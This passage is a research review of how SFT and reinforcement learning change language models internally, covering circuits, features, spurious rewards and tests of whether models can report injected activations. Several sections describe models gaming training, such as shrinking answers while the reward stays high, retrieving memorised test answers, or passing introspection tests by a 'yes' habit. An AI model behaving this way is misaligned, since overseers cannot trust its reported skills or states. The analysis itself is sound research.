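A feature can be active when the model answers correctly without causing the correct answer. Researchers test whether it is a cause by removing the feature (ablation) or adding it (steering). If accuracy falls when the feature is removed, the model depended on it. If adding the feature to the starting model reproduces the effect of training, the feature is sufficient to cause that effect.

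### Circuits before and after training

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT and with a GRPO variant using 0/1 rewards. They then searched for the attention heads the model needed for chemistry questions.

| | Starting model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
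| Heads in the circuit | 297 | about 265 | about 296 |
| Share of all heads | 51.6% | 46.0% | 51.4% |
| Original circuit heads still in the circuit | 100% | 52% | 68% |
| Overlap expected by chance | | 46% | 51% |

The last row is simple arithmetic and does not appear in the paper. If a circuit contains 46% of all heads, chosen at random, it will on average contain 46% of the original circuit. Reinforcement learning therefore kept 17 percentage points more of the original circuit than chance, and SFT only 6. SFT's small margin could mean that it reorganised the model thoroughly, or that the search finds different heads each time. Running the search twice on the same model would help to distinguish these explanations, but Rojas Nunez and colleagues do not report the overlap between repeated runs.

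The comparison has two other weaknesses. First, the reinforcement-learning run started from the SFT model, so the two methods had different starting points. If SFT had already dropped half of the original heads, reinforcement learning must have brought some of them back. Second, the circuits come from the task the models were learning, whereas the tests for forgetting covered common sense, factual accuracy, following instructions and programming. A change in the chemistry heads after chemistry training could therefore reflect learning rather than damage.

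One of their measures relates more directly to label priors. In some paired questions, they swapped the answer key so that a different option was correct, then measured how strongly the retained heads influenced the answer. A model that always answers "A" would presumably score near zero. After one pass over the data, the score was 15.8 with reinforcement learning and 10.4 with SFT. After two passes, it was 10.6 and 6.3. The heads had more influence after reinforcement learning, but both scores fell as training continued. Without a score for the starting model, one can't tell whether either method improved on it.

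### RL's Razor

A popular explanation for the difference is that reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found that SFT and reinforcement learning reached similar performance on a new task, but reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the trained model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from the starting model's, as measured by KL divergence. They argue that, among the many ways to solve a task, on-policy training favours those close to the starting model, while SFT can end up arbitrarily far from it.

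A short calculation shows why sampling has this effect. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model and $C(x)$ the set of correct answers to question $x$. For any model $\pi$ that gives only correct answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid C(x))\big) - \ln \pi_0(C(x))$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the first term on the right is zero only when $\pi$ equals the starting model restricted to its correct answers. The closest solution therefore drops the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their original proportions.

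Suppose that, for a light parcel, the starting model answers "fits" 40% of the time, "yes" 10% of the time, and something wrong otherwise. The closest perfect model answers "fits" 80% of the time and "yes" 20%, and its divergence from the starting model is ln 2, or 0.69. If the training answers are all "yes", SFT moves the model to a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30. A policy gradient may amplify "fits" until it is the only answer, as in Geodesic's analysis, but the divergence would be only 0.92.

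This advantage exists only when a question has several correct answers. If "yes" is the only accepted word, both methods train the model toward the same output, and a perfect answer has a divergence of $-\ln p_c$, where $p_c$ is the starting probability of the correct answer. The principle then gives no basis for preferring either method on the training questions.

A preference for staying close to the starting model makes the shortcut harder to remove when that model has collapsed to one answer. Suppose the starting model says "yes" with 99% probability for every parcel, and 30% of the parcels are too heavy. A model that always says "yes" has a divergence of about 0.01 from the starting model. A model that answers every question correctly has an average divergence of about 1.39, because it has to reverse the starting model's answer on the heavy parcels.

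KL divergence also compares only outputs, so on training data without overweight parcels it can't distinguish comparing from always saying "yes".

Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that their reinforcement-learning model had a larger KL divergence than their SFT model, although it kept more of the circuit. They conclude that closeness in outputs may not predict what happens inside the model. However, they measured the divergence on tests of old abilities, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task, so both results could be right.

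### Features that SFT and reinforcement learning change

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, made a cleaner comparison. They trained the same starting model on the same dataset with each method, updating all parameters, and did this for both Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B. These are some of the scores:

| Model | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ | ARC-Challenge |
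|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.0% | 20.1% | 78.5% | 36.0% |
| after SFT | 68.4% | 19.6% | 51.8% | 34.4% |
| after reinforcement learning | 77.0% | 50.5% | 89.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 77.6% | 86.9% | 41.9% |
| after SFT | 69.2% | 30.1% | 79.4% | 37.0% |
| after reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 76.1% | 90.7% | 42.5% |

To see how far a feature belongs to one model, Shi and colleagues compare how strongly the crosscoder uses it to rebuild each model's activations:

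$$\mathrm{NRN} = \frac{\|W_{\text{trained}}\|_1}{\|W_{\text{start}}\|_1 + \|W_{\text{trained}}\|_1}$$

Each $W$ is the direction the crosscoder uses for that feature in one of the models, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of its absolute values. A score of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a score near 1 means the feature is specific to the trained model. Most features scored about 0.5 with either method. SFT quickly added many specialised features, which then stayed stable, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training.

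They also looked for features that cause the better generalisation. For each task, they took the questions that the starting model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right, and selected the features that were more active at the last token in the reinforcement-learning model than in the starting model. They kept only the features selected on every task. Disabling these features made the reinforcement-learning model generalise significantly worse, and amplifying them improved the starting model.

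This is causal evidence that the features matter, but it doesn't show what they do. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so Qwen3-4B-Base's 20.1% is about what it would score by guessing or by always choosing the same letter. A base model can also score this badly because it doesn't give its answer in the expected form. So features that separate failure from success on every task could be helping the model give its answer in the expected form rather than reason better. Counting how often each model chose each letter would show whether reinforcement learning had removed an answer-position prior here.

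### A large effect on formatting

Results from Du and colleagues give some support to the formatting explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO, saved 13 checkpoints over 600 steps, and trained a single SAE on activations from all of them. Because the checkpoints share one SAE, a feature means the same thing at each of them. The study did not include an SFT model for comparison, so it doesn't show whether SFT would produce different changes.

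About ten features accounted for much of the change. The largest change was 0.013 in the SAE for layer 6 and 0.060 in the SAE for layer 27, which is close to the output. Features for arithmetic operators, LaTeX markers and the boundaries between steps became more active, while features for the objects and units in the problem became less active.

The reward required both a correct number and a particular wrapper around it, so Du and colleagues scored the two separately. They also added the strengthened features to the starting model:

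| | Correct and in the wrapper | Correct in any form | Uses the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 120 problems. If so, reinforcement learning raised the number answered correctly in any format from 33 to only 37, which could easily be chance. Most of the measured gain came from the model writing its answers where the scoring program could find them. According to the abstract, steering recovers about 80% of the gain from training, but in this table steering gains slightly more than training did, so the 80% figure is doubtful.

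Training for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate raised the share of correct math answers in any form from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues also identified a small set of features that the model needs for arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed the score by less than one point.

Adding the arithmetic features to the starting model recovered only about 6 points of a 34-point gain. The trained model kept these features active while it wrote its solution, but in the starting model they faded. The mechanism was partly present before training, and training made it more reliable.

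The starting model could also solve many of the problems. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. With sampling, the starting model solved them on 23.5% of attempts, and it solved each one at least once in 64 attempts. On GSM8K, a few worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as training (74.8% against 76.0%), but they fell short of it on the harder MATH-500 (45.2% against 61.4%).

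Judging a model by its features can be misleading. In one training run, the average answer to the training questions shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because the model had learned to write only a final answer. On new questions it still wrote normal solutions, and the arithmetic features remained active. A model can thus learn a shortcut for the training questions while keeping an existing mechanism intact.

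The SAE also left about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and a direction that pushes every answer towards "yes" could be in that unexplained part.

### A few relevant bits

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) attributes the smaller changes under policy-gradient training to the amount of information in the training signal. A written solution contains many details unrelated to whether it is right, such as word choice, and SFT trains the model to reproduce them all. A reward contains far less information, but all of it concerns whether the model succeeded.

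Suppose the model samples $k$ answers to a question and each earns 0 or 1. The answers come from the model itself, so without the rewards they reveal nothing about which answer is right. A reward that is 1 with probability $p$ has an entropy, or average information content, of

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is at most 1 bit, which it reaches at $p = 0.5$. The entropy of several rewards together cannot exceed the sum of their separate entropies, so

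$$H(R_1,\dots,R_k) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} H(R_i) \;=\; k\,H(p) \;\le\; k$$

Eight binary rewards carry at most 8 bits. If the model is right 70% of the time, the limit is about 7.1 bits, and at 99% it is about 0.65 bits. A 200-token solution in which the model gives each token a probability of one half contains 200 bits.

Morris and colleagues tested the idea by training very few parameters. Their method, TinyLoRA, freezes the network's original weights and trains a few shared numbers that determine an update to all of them. With 13 trained parameters, or 26 bytes, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K with GRPO and 83% with SFT. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. SFT performed best with at least a million trained parameters.

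The size of the gain is uncertain. The untrained model scored 76% according to the paper's text but 88.2% according to a table, which lists 76.0% for the smaller 3-billion-parameter model. If 88.2% is right, training 13 parameters with GRPO added only about 3 points, and SFT made the model worse. GRPO training on harder problems produced a clearer gain. The average over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when 13 parameters were trained, and to 55.2% when all 7.6 billion were.

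The bound alone can't explain why 13 parameters were enough. Three passes over 7,500 problems with 4 samples each give 90,000 rewards, so the bound is 90,000 bits, while 13 parameters of 16 bits each can store only 208 bits. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. They add that Qwen may have seen similar problems before. Llama needed about ten times as many parameters to reach the same performance.

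For yes/no answers, the argument implies no advantage for reinforcement learning, because a reward reveals the correct answer just as an SFT label does. With a 70/30 label prior and no other knowledge, the correct answer carries about 0.88 bits of information, however many samples the model draws.

"Relevant" here also means only "correlated with the reward". Saying "yes" is correlated with it when 70% of the parcels are within the limit, so the label prior counts as signal. A single parameter that adds 0.85 to the log-odds of "yes" is enough to move a model from 50/50 to the label prior, and increasing it further produces majority collapse. A tiny update can therefore install a label-prior shortcut at least as easily as it can improve reasoning.

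### Rewards that activate memorised answers

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a shortcut even when the rewards contain no useful information. Earlier work found that Qwen2.5-Math models improved on standard mathematics tests when trained with random rewards, rewards for format alone, or rewards for wrong answers. If a reward doesn't depend on the answer, the average policy gradient is zero, for the same reason that a baseline has no average effect. Any improvement from such a reward must therefore come from something else in the training and in the model.

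Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that training on spurious rewards makes a model retrieve answers it memorised during pretraining. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a copy trained this way. As training with wrong answers continued, the copy became more certain of the correct answers in MATH-500, a test that probably appeared in its pretraining data, but worse at predicting the full text of the problems and answers. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, which showed no signs of having memorised the test, got worse at predicting both the correct answers and the full text.

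To locate the change, Yan and colleagues copied activations from the trained model into the starting model, one layer at a time. Copying the MLP activations restored much more of the accuracy than copying the attention-head activations. The effect stayed strong up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval and that later layers adapt to the result.

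They then reset some of the trained model's MLPs to their original weights and tested it on questions they call leaked:

| Model | MATH-500, leaked questions | MinervaMath, leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on spurious rewards | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Starting model | 78% | 50% |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath. But these layers are not sufficient by themselves. When Yan and colleagues kept the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22, the model scored 46% on MinervaMath, slightly less than the starting model.

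How much this reveals about memory depends on which questions really leaked. Yan and colleagues count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This evidence is indirect, because a model can also improve by formatting its answers better. The starting model also gets 78% of these supposedly failed MATH-500 questions right in the later test. Many may be borderline, and if so, almost any disturbance could lower the score.

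Accuracy on LiveMathBench, a newer test that they treat as free of leaks, stayed at 70% whichever layers they reset. They also built a detector that weakens selected neurons only when a prompt looks memorised. It acted on 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions and removed 19 correct answers, but it did not act on any of 100 LiveMathBench questions or the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a recent mathematics competition. These results make it unlikely that general damage explains the whole effect.

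The layer numbers apply only to Qwen models with contaminated tests, and a memorised answer is a different shortcut from a label prior. Still, these results show that drawing on what the starting model already contains is not always good, because reinforcement learning made the model use answers it had already memorised more often. Correct rewards would not necessarily prevent this, since a memorised correct answer earns the full reward.

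### Whether the answer follows from the reasoning

*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports interventions on the text instead of the activations. Fu, Bao and colleagues replaced the model's written reasoning with random reasoning and measured how much accuracy fell. Separately, they added a hint to the question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. In the ideal structure, the reasoning affects the answer and the hint doesn't. If neither affects the answer, they call the structure "isolation" and compare it to memorising.

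They studied each kind of training on six tasks in arithmetic, mathematics and logic. The effects below are averages, as shares of the largest possible fall in accuracy:

| Model | Tasks with the ideal structure | Effect of the reasoning | Effect of the hint | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 3 | 39.9% | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Mistral-7B, SFT | 0 | 32.4% | 39.4% | 30.0% |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 1 | 30.1% | 19.7% | 27.5% |
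| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 | 61.2% | 7.5% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GRPO | 4 | 58.7% | 5.5% | 62% |

After SFT, Mistral depended less on its reasoning and slightly more on hints. SFT on a stronger model's reasoning had little effect on the structure. A version of Qwen2.5-32B trained this way was more accurate than the ordinary instruction-tuned version, but both had the ideal structure on three tasks.

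DPO nearly halved the effect of hints, but four of the six tasks ended up in isolation, meaning that hints had little effect on the model's answers and replacing its reasoning didn't lower its accuracy. This isn't clearly an improvement, because a model that always outputs "yes" would produce the same results.

GRPO produced the largest increase in ideal structures, from one task to four, even though the average effect of the reasoning fell slightly. The gain came from smaller effects of hints. The clearest reductions were on MATH500, from 13.1% to zero, and on the logic test ProofWriter, from 11.2% to 1.5%. Some reductions were slight, but because Fu and colleagues count only statistically significant effects, a fall from 3.1% to 1.9% on the logic test LogiQA was enough to change its label to ideal. On addition, the effect of the hint rose from 7.2% to 20.4%.

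They also tested reliance on irrelevant content by adding useless numbers to the MATH500 problems. Over 2,000 steps of GRPO, the relative drop in accuracy caused by these numbers shrank from 39% to about 17%. Trained on the same data, Qwen2.5-3B scored higher on the ordinary problems after SFT on written solutions, but higher on the altered ones after GRPO. These results are some of the better evidence that reinforcement learning reduces reliance on misleading features. Checkpoints with more ideal structures tended to show less reliance on the useless numbers, but the correlation of −0.68 was not quite significant (p = 0.065).

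A model can have the ideal structure and still use a label-prior shortcut. It can guess within its reasoning by writing "less than the limit, so yes" for every parcel. This model can still pass because random reasoning can change its answer and a hint may have no effect. Changing the parcel's weight would reveal the shortcut.

### Why preservation does not show removal

Circuit overlap, shared features and KL divergence all compare a trained model with its starting model. They can show whether training did damage only if the starting model was using something useful. If the starting model was guessing, a training method that preserves everything will also preserve the guessing.

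Suppose the starting model has heads that compare the two weights, plus a constant bias of 0.85 towards "yes" in the log-odds. One method might remove the bias by changing a single number, while another trains on the same questions and leaves the bias in place. If both preserve every head, circuit overlap would be 100% in both cases, even though only the first method removed the shortcut. A third method could also remove the bias but rebuild half of the heads, which would lower its circuit overlap.

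The evidence that policy-gradient training changes a model less than SFT does is therefore most useful when the starting model already answers from the content of the question. In that case, it may help explain why SFT damaged old abilities in the tests with changed rules. It doesn't show that a policy gradient would correct a model that had learned to say "yes", and the calculation for the collapsed guesser suggests that such a correction would require a large change.

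None of the comparisons above started from a model known to have a label-prior shortcut. A direct test would start from one, such as a model that Mishra and colleagues trained on data where the answer was always A. Researchers would continue training one copy with SFT and another with a policy gradient, using the same shuffled questions. Before and after training, they would copy the activations for the correct option's content from one question into another and measure how often the chosen letter changed to match. They would also measure how strongly the model favours A when the options contain no useful content. If the letter changed to match more often after training and the preference for A weakened, the model would have gained a mechanism for choosing by content and lost the shortcut.

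## A test case in which models report their own internal states

Researchers can check a language model's reports about its own activations by changing those activations themselves. For example, they record the activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for unrelated words, which leaves a vector that represents bread. On some trials they add this vector to the residual stream, and on others they add nothing. Each time, they ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced this test in 2025 with Claude models, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* applies it to models with public weights.

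The task suits a comparison of training methods because the experimenters set the right answer by choosing whether to inject the vector. The wording can be identical on both kinds of trial, so only the activations distinguish them. A model that does not use the injection can rely only on a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no".

If a model trains on such trials, its label prior is the share of them that contain an injection. But many of the tested models had never trained on the question. Their tendency came from other training, in which chat models may learn to deny having thoughts. This tendency isn't strictly a label prior, but it affects the scores in the same way.

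### How a "yes" habit can look like detection

The true-positive rate is the share of injected trials on which the model reports an injection. The false-positive rate is the share of clean trials on which it does so. Suppose two models each get 100 trials of each kind:

| | "Yes" on injected trials | "Yes" on clean trials | Difference | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 90 | 90 | 0 points | 50% |
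| Model D | 40 | 0 | 40 points | 70% |

Model C's true-positive rate is more than twice Model D's, but Model C answers "yes" just as often when there is nothing to detect. Balanced accuracy is 50% plus half the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates.

The base version of Gemma3-27B behaves like a less extreme Model C. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the model reports an injection on about 40% of injected trials and 42.3% of clean ones. A habit of answering "no" can also hide detection. In *Latent Introspection*, a prompt with accurate information about how introspection works in AI systems raised a Qwen model's true-positive rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

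Comparing the rates of "yes" on injected and clean trials doesn't rule out every shortcut, because the injection itself may push the model towards "yes" whatever the question. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are −2 on clean trials (a probability of 12%) and any injection adds 2. The model then answers "yes" on 50% of injected trials, a difference of 38 percentage points, but the same push would also make "yes" more likely on a question about the weather.

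Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, tested for this with questions whose answer is obviously "no", such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" They compared logits instead of answers because a small push towards "yes" rarely changes the answer to such a question. In Llama-3.1-8B, injections raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" equally for these questions and for questions about detecting an injection. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the correlation between the two shifts was 0.999, and the average difference was practically zero. So the apparent detection in this model was entirely a push towards "yes". Hahami and colleagues note that Lindsey ran a similar control on Claude and found no increase in "yes" answers.

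*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests the explanation in another way. If a vector pushes the model towards "yes" along a single direction, the opposite vector should push it towards "no". The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the result and its opposite. In 23.3% of the pairs, both triggered detection. A single linear push can't explain this, although a model that says "yes" whenever something disturbs it could produce the same result.

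The reported absence of false positives in Gemma holds for prompts that number the trial from 1 to 10, but with some other numbers the model reports injections that never happened. For example, "Trial 30" reliably makes it report a thought about apples.

### The OLMo checkpoints

OLMo-3.1-32B has a public checkpoint from each stage of its training, so researchers can see when detection appears. After pretraining, and again after SFT, the model often reported injections on clean trials and could not distinguish those trials from ones with injections. After the next stage, preference training with DPO, the false positive rate fell to about 0%, and the model detected a moderate share of the injections.

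To find the cause, the researchers returned to the SFT checkpoint and trained small add-on adapters on 5,000 preference pairs, changing one part of the training at a time. The table gives the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate:

| Training after the SFT checkpoint | Difference, in points |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO, shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| DPO, reversed preferences | −21.8 |
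| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| SFT on the preferred answers, with a KL penalty | −15.6 |
| SFT on the rejected answers | −16.2 |

Given the paper's uncertainties of 1.6 to 3.6 points, SFT on the preferred answers left the model about where it started. After DPO, which used the same kind of data but also made the rejected answers less probable, the model could detect injections. Another loss that contrasts the two answers worked equally well (+14.3). Adding a KL penalty to SFT did not help, so staying close to the starting model, which Shenfeld and colleagues link to less forgetting, doesn't explain the gain.

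The negative values could come from incoherent responses rather than from SFT teaching the model to give wrong answers. Strong injections can make a model incoherent, and the language model that judged the responses counted incoherent ones as failures to detect. Suppose a model tends to say "yes" on half of all trials, regardless of whether there was an injection, and the injection garbles a quarter of its answers. Its true-positive rate would be 37.5% and its false-positive rate 50%. The difference of −12.5 points is close to the values in the table.

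The shuffled preferences should carry no information about which answer is better, and DPO on them did not produce detection. It still raised the difference by about 12 points, nearly half of the total gain from DPO. A model can also go from a negative difference to zero merely by no longer claiming injections, so part of the gain may come from losing the habit of answering "yes".

This result is evidence that lowering the probability of worse answers can help, but it supports on-policy reward only indirectly because DPO isn't a policy-gradient method. The training also wasn't aimed at detection. The preference pairs covered several subject areas, and the effect remained when any one area was left out.

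OLMo's final checkpoint went through reinforcement learning, but only after DPO. The model could already detect injections by then, so this checkpoint can't show whether reinforcement learning would have produced the ability from the SFT model.

### A default answer that evidence can override

The researchers then looked for the circuit behind detection in Gemma3-27B and found "gate" features that push the model towards "no" and are most active when there is no injection. Many features in earlier layers respond to injections of different concepts and suppress the gates. When the researchers set the gates' activity on injected trials to its level on clean trials, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' activity from injected trials into clean ones made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time.

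In this case, a default answer of "no" is part of the detection mechanism. The model changes that answer when the evidence is strong enough, much as a model that compares weights well can overcome a bias of 0.85 towards "yes". The 200 features that pushed most strongly towards "yes" had no meaningful causal effect on detection.

The gates responded much more weakly to injections in Gemma's base model than in its chat version, so later training seems to have developed this response. The comparison doesn't show that preference training built the circuit, because it doesn't cover the separate training stages between the two versions.

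### Supervised training on the task itself

SFT can teach detection when the training examples contain injections. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the researchers froze Gemma and trained a single vector that they added to its activations. They trained it on supervised answers to 8,000 trials, half of which included an injection. On 100 concepts not in the training data, detection rose by 74.7 points with no false positives. The failure of SFT in the OLMo experiment therefore can't be a general limit of the supervised loss.

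Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven chat models this way on 500 concepts and tested them on another 121. Qwen2.5-32B's detection rate rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, and Gemma 2 9B's rose from 0% to 90.8%. Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%. None of the models reported an injection on the clean test trials.

Three quarters of the detection examples contained a concept vector. In the rest, the researchers injected random noise or nothing, and the right answer was that no concept had been injected. A model that always reported an injection would have been right about 75% of the time, but the models still learned to use their activations.

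In one variant, the researchers injected the vectors a quarter of the way through Gemma 2 9B, and the trained model claimed an injection on every clean trial. This would be expected if SFT can't find a usable signal and the user takes the model's most probable answer. However, the paper describes the model as always claiming detection but gives a detection rate of 44% on injected trials, which seem inconsistent.

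The training also taught a fairly narrow skill. When Rivera and Africa computed vectors for the same purpose by other methods, the models detected those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors but missed nearly all the others. Training lowered Gemma's score on GSM8K from 82.8% to 13.0%, though weakening the adapter recovered some of this loss.

The answer words can also be a shortcut. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman varied them while training Gemma 3 27B in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*. Some prompts asked for "yes" or "no", others for "east" if a concept vector had been injected and "west" if not, or for "former" and "latter". Each prompt appeared equally often with and without an injection. The model detected new concept vectors with 100% accuracy, so it can't have relied on a preference for "yes". But the test reused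 prompts from training, so it doesn't show whether the model could handle new answer words. Learning to detect injections transferred only to a limited extent to naming the injected concept.

### Ten positions instead of "yes" and "no"

Hahami and colleagues replaced the yes/no question with a choice among ten numbered sentences. They injected a vector at one sentence and asked the model for that sentence's number. In training, each position was equally likely to be correct. In the test, they injected at each sentence in turn, so a model that always gives the same number scores exactly 10%. A general shift towards "yes" can't raise the score either.

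They then used SFT to increase the probability of the correct number. Averaged over all tested layers and strengths, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% |

The smallest model went from chance to well above it, which is clear evidence that SFT can teach a model to use an injected signal. When trained on random noise instead of concept vectors, it reached only 14.9%.

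They also claim that the skill transfers to a second task, in which the model says which of two sentences received the stronger injection. Llama 1B's average rose from 30.2% to 52.2% without training on this task. But chance is 50%, and a model that always gives the same sentence number would also score 50%, because the test swaps the two strengths. The initial score, far below chance, suggests that the model responded to the injections in some way, but the gain could mean only that it stopped favouring the weaker injection.

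### What a policy gradient would probably do

None of these studies used policy gradient to train a model to detect injections, and it seems no other published work has, with or without a matched SFT run. The formulas for the two updates still allow a prediction for a simple case.

Suppose half of the trials have an injection and training can change only the model's general tendency to say "yes". Let $p$ be the true-positive rate and $q$ the false-positive rate. The pushes towards "yes" are proportional to

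$$\text{SFT:}\quad (1-p) - q \qquad\qquad \text{policy gradient:}\quad p(1-p) - q(1-q)$$

If the model detects injections better than chance ($p > q$), both gradients are zero only at $q = 1-p$, where its miss rate equals its false-positive rate. If every injection shifts the log-odds equally, a model that starts with a true-positive rate of 40% and a false-positive rate of 1% would end up at about 89% and 11% with either method. SFT's initial gradient is about 2.6 times as large as the policy gradient.

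*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports a similar effect from removing the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Much of the original model's poor performance thus came from its reluctance to answer "yes".

The methods would differ more on injections that the model never reports. At the usual strength, Gemma never detected 63 of the 500 concepts in 100 trials each. GRPO would almost never sample a correct answer for these concepts, while SFT would supply one every time.

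### Reading a state or guessing it from the text

A model can report an internal state correctly without basing the report on that state. Suppose a neuron is usually active when the text is about money. A model asked how active the neuron is could notice the word "bank" and guess a high value without reading the neuron. Researchers call this causal bypass.

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report a neuron's activation, an attention weight, or whether an SAE feature was active. They first tested the reports on natural values. Then they replaced the value inside the network with another and checked whether the report changed to match.

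After ordinary SFT, the models reported natural values well. When the experimenters replaced the values, the models did no better than chance for late layers and for tokens before the end of the text. They had learned to predict the values from other information that correlated with them. They did better for early layers close to the question, where the correlation between the reported values and the replacement values reached 0.86.

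The SAE features also have a very uneven label prior because each is active on fewer than 1% of tokens. Tang and colleagues therefore measured balanced accuracy for these features.

Their remedy was to replace values during training as well. The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{natural}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replaced}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

where the first term is the error on natural values and the second the error on replaced ones. The last term penalises changes to the model's ordinary predictions, and $w$ and $\beta$ set the balance. On trials with a replaced value, guessing from the text gives the wrong answer. The model has to read the value.

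This corrected most of the causal bypass, while performance on natural values stayed about the same or improved slightly. The advantage over ordinary SFT was larger on text that differed more from the training data, such as Bengali. The skill generalized to new token positions but not to neurons or layers missing from the training data.

Both versions of the training were supervised, so the improvement came from examples that contradicted the shortcut. Policy-gradient training would probably need the same examples, because on natural values the model could also earn the reward by guessing well from the text.

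### Detecting an injection or noticing something odd

The usual detection test has a similar weakness. "Someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model can pass by responding to anything unusual. To separate the two, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a third kind of trial. They left the activations unchanged but began the prompt with lines such as "You are obsessed with" followed by a concept.

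Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B passed the usual test, with few false positives on ordinary clean trials. But they often reported an injection when only the prompt was unusual. When Singh and colleagues added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma-3-27B, the main model in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also largely passed the usual test but failed the three-answer test.

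A model that responds to anything unusual does more than give a fixed answer, because its reports change with its activations. The criticism is therefore about what the models detect, and doesn't show that they succeeded only by habitually answering "yes". But their strong preferences for one answer in the three-way test show that such a habit can return when the question becomes harder.

Singh and colleagues did not test models trained specifically for detection, but they expect that training could teach a model to separate the two kinds of intervention. Rivera and Africa's results partly support this, because their trained Gemma correctly rejected random noise as strong as the concept vectors 94% of the time. Training on unusual prompts with "no injection" as the correct answer would give a model the counterexamples it needs to tell a strange prompt from a changed activation.
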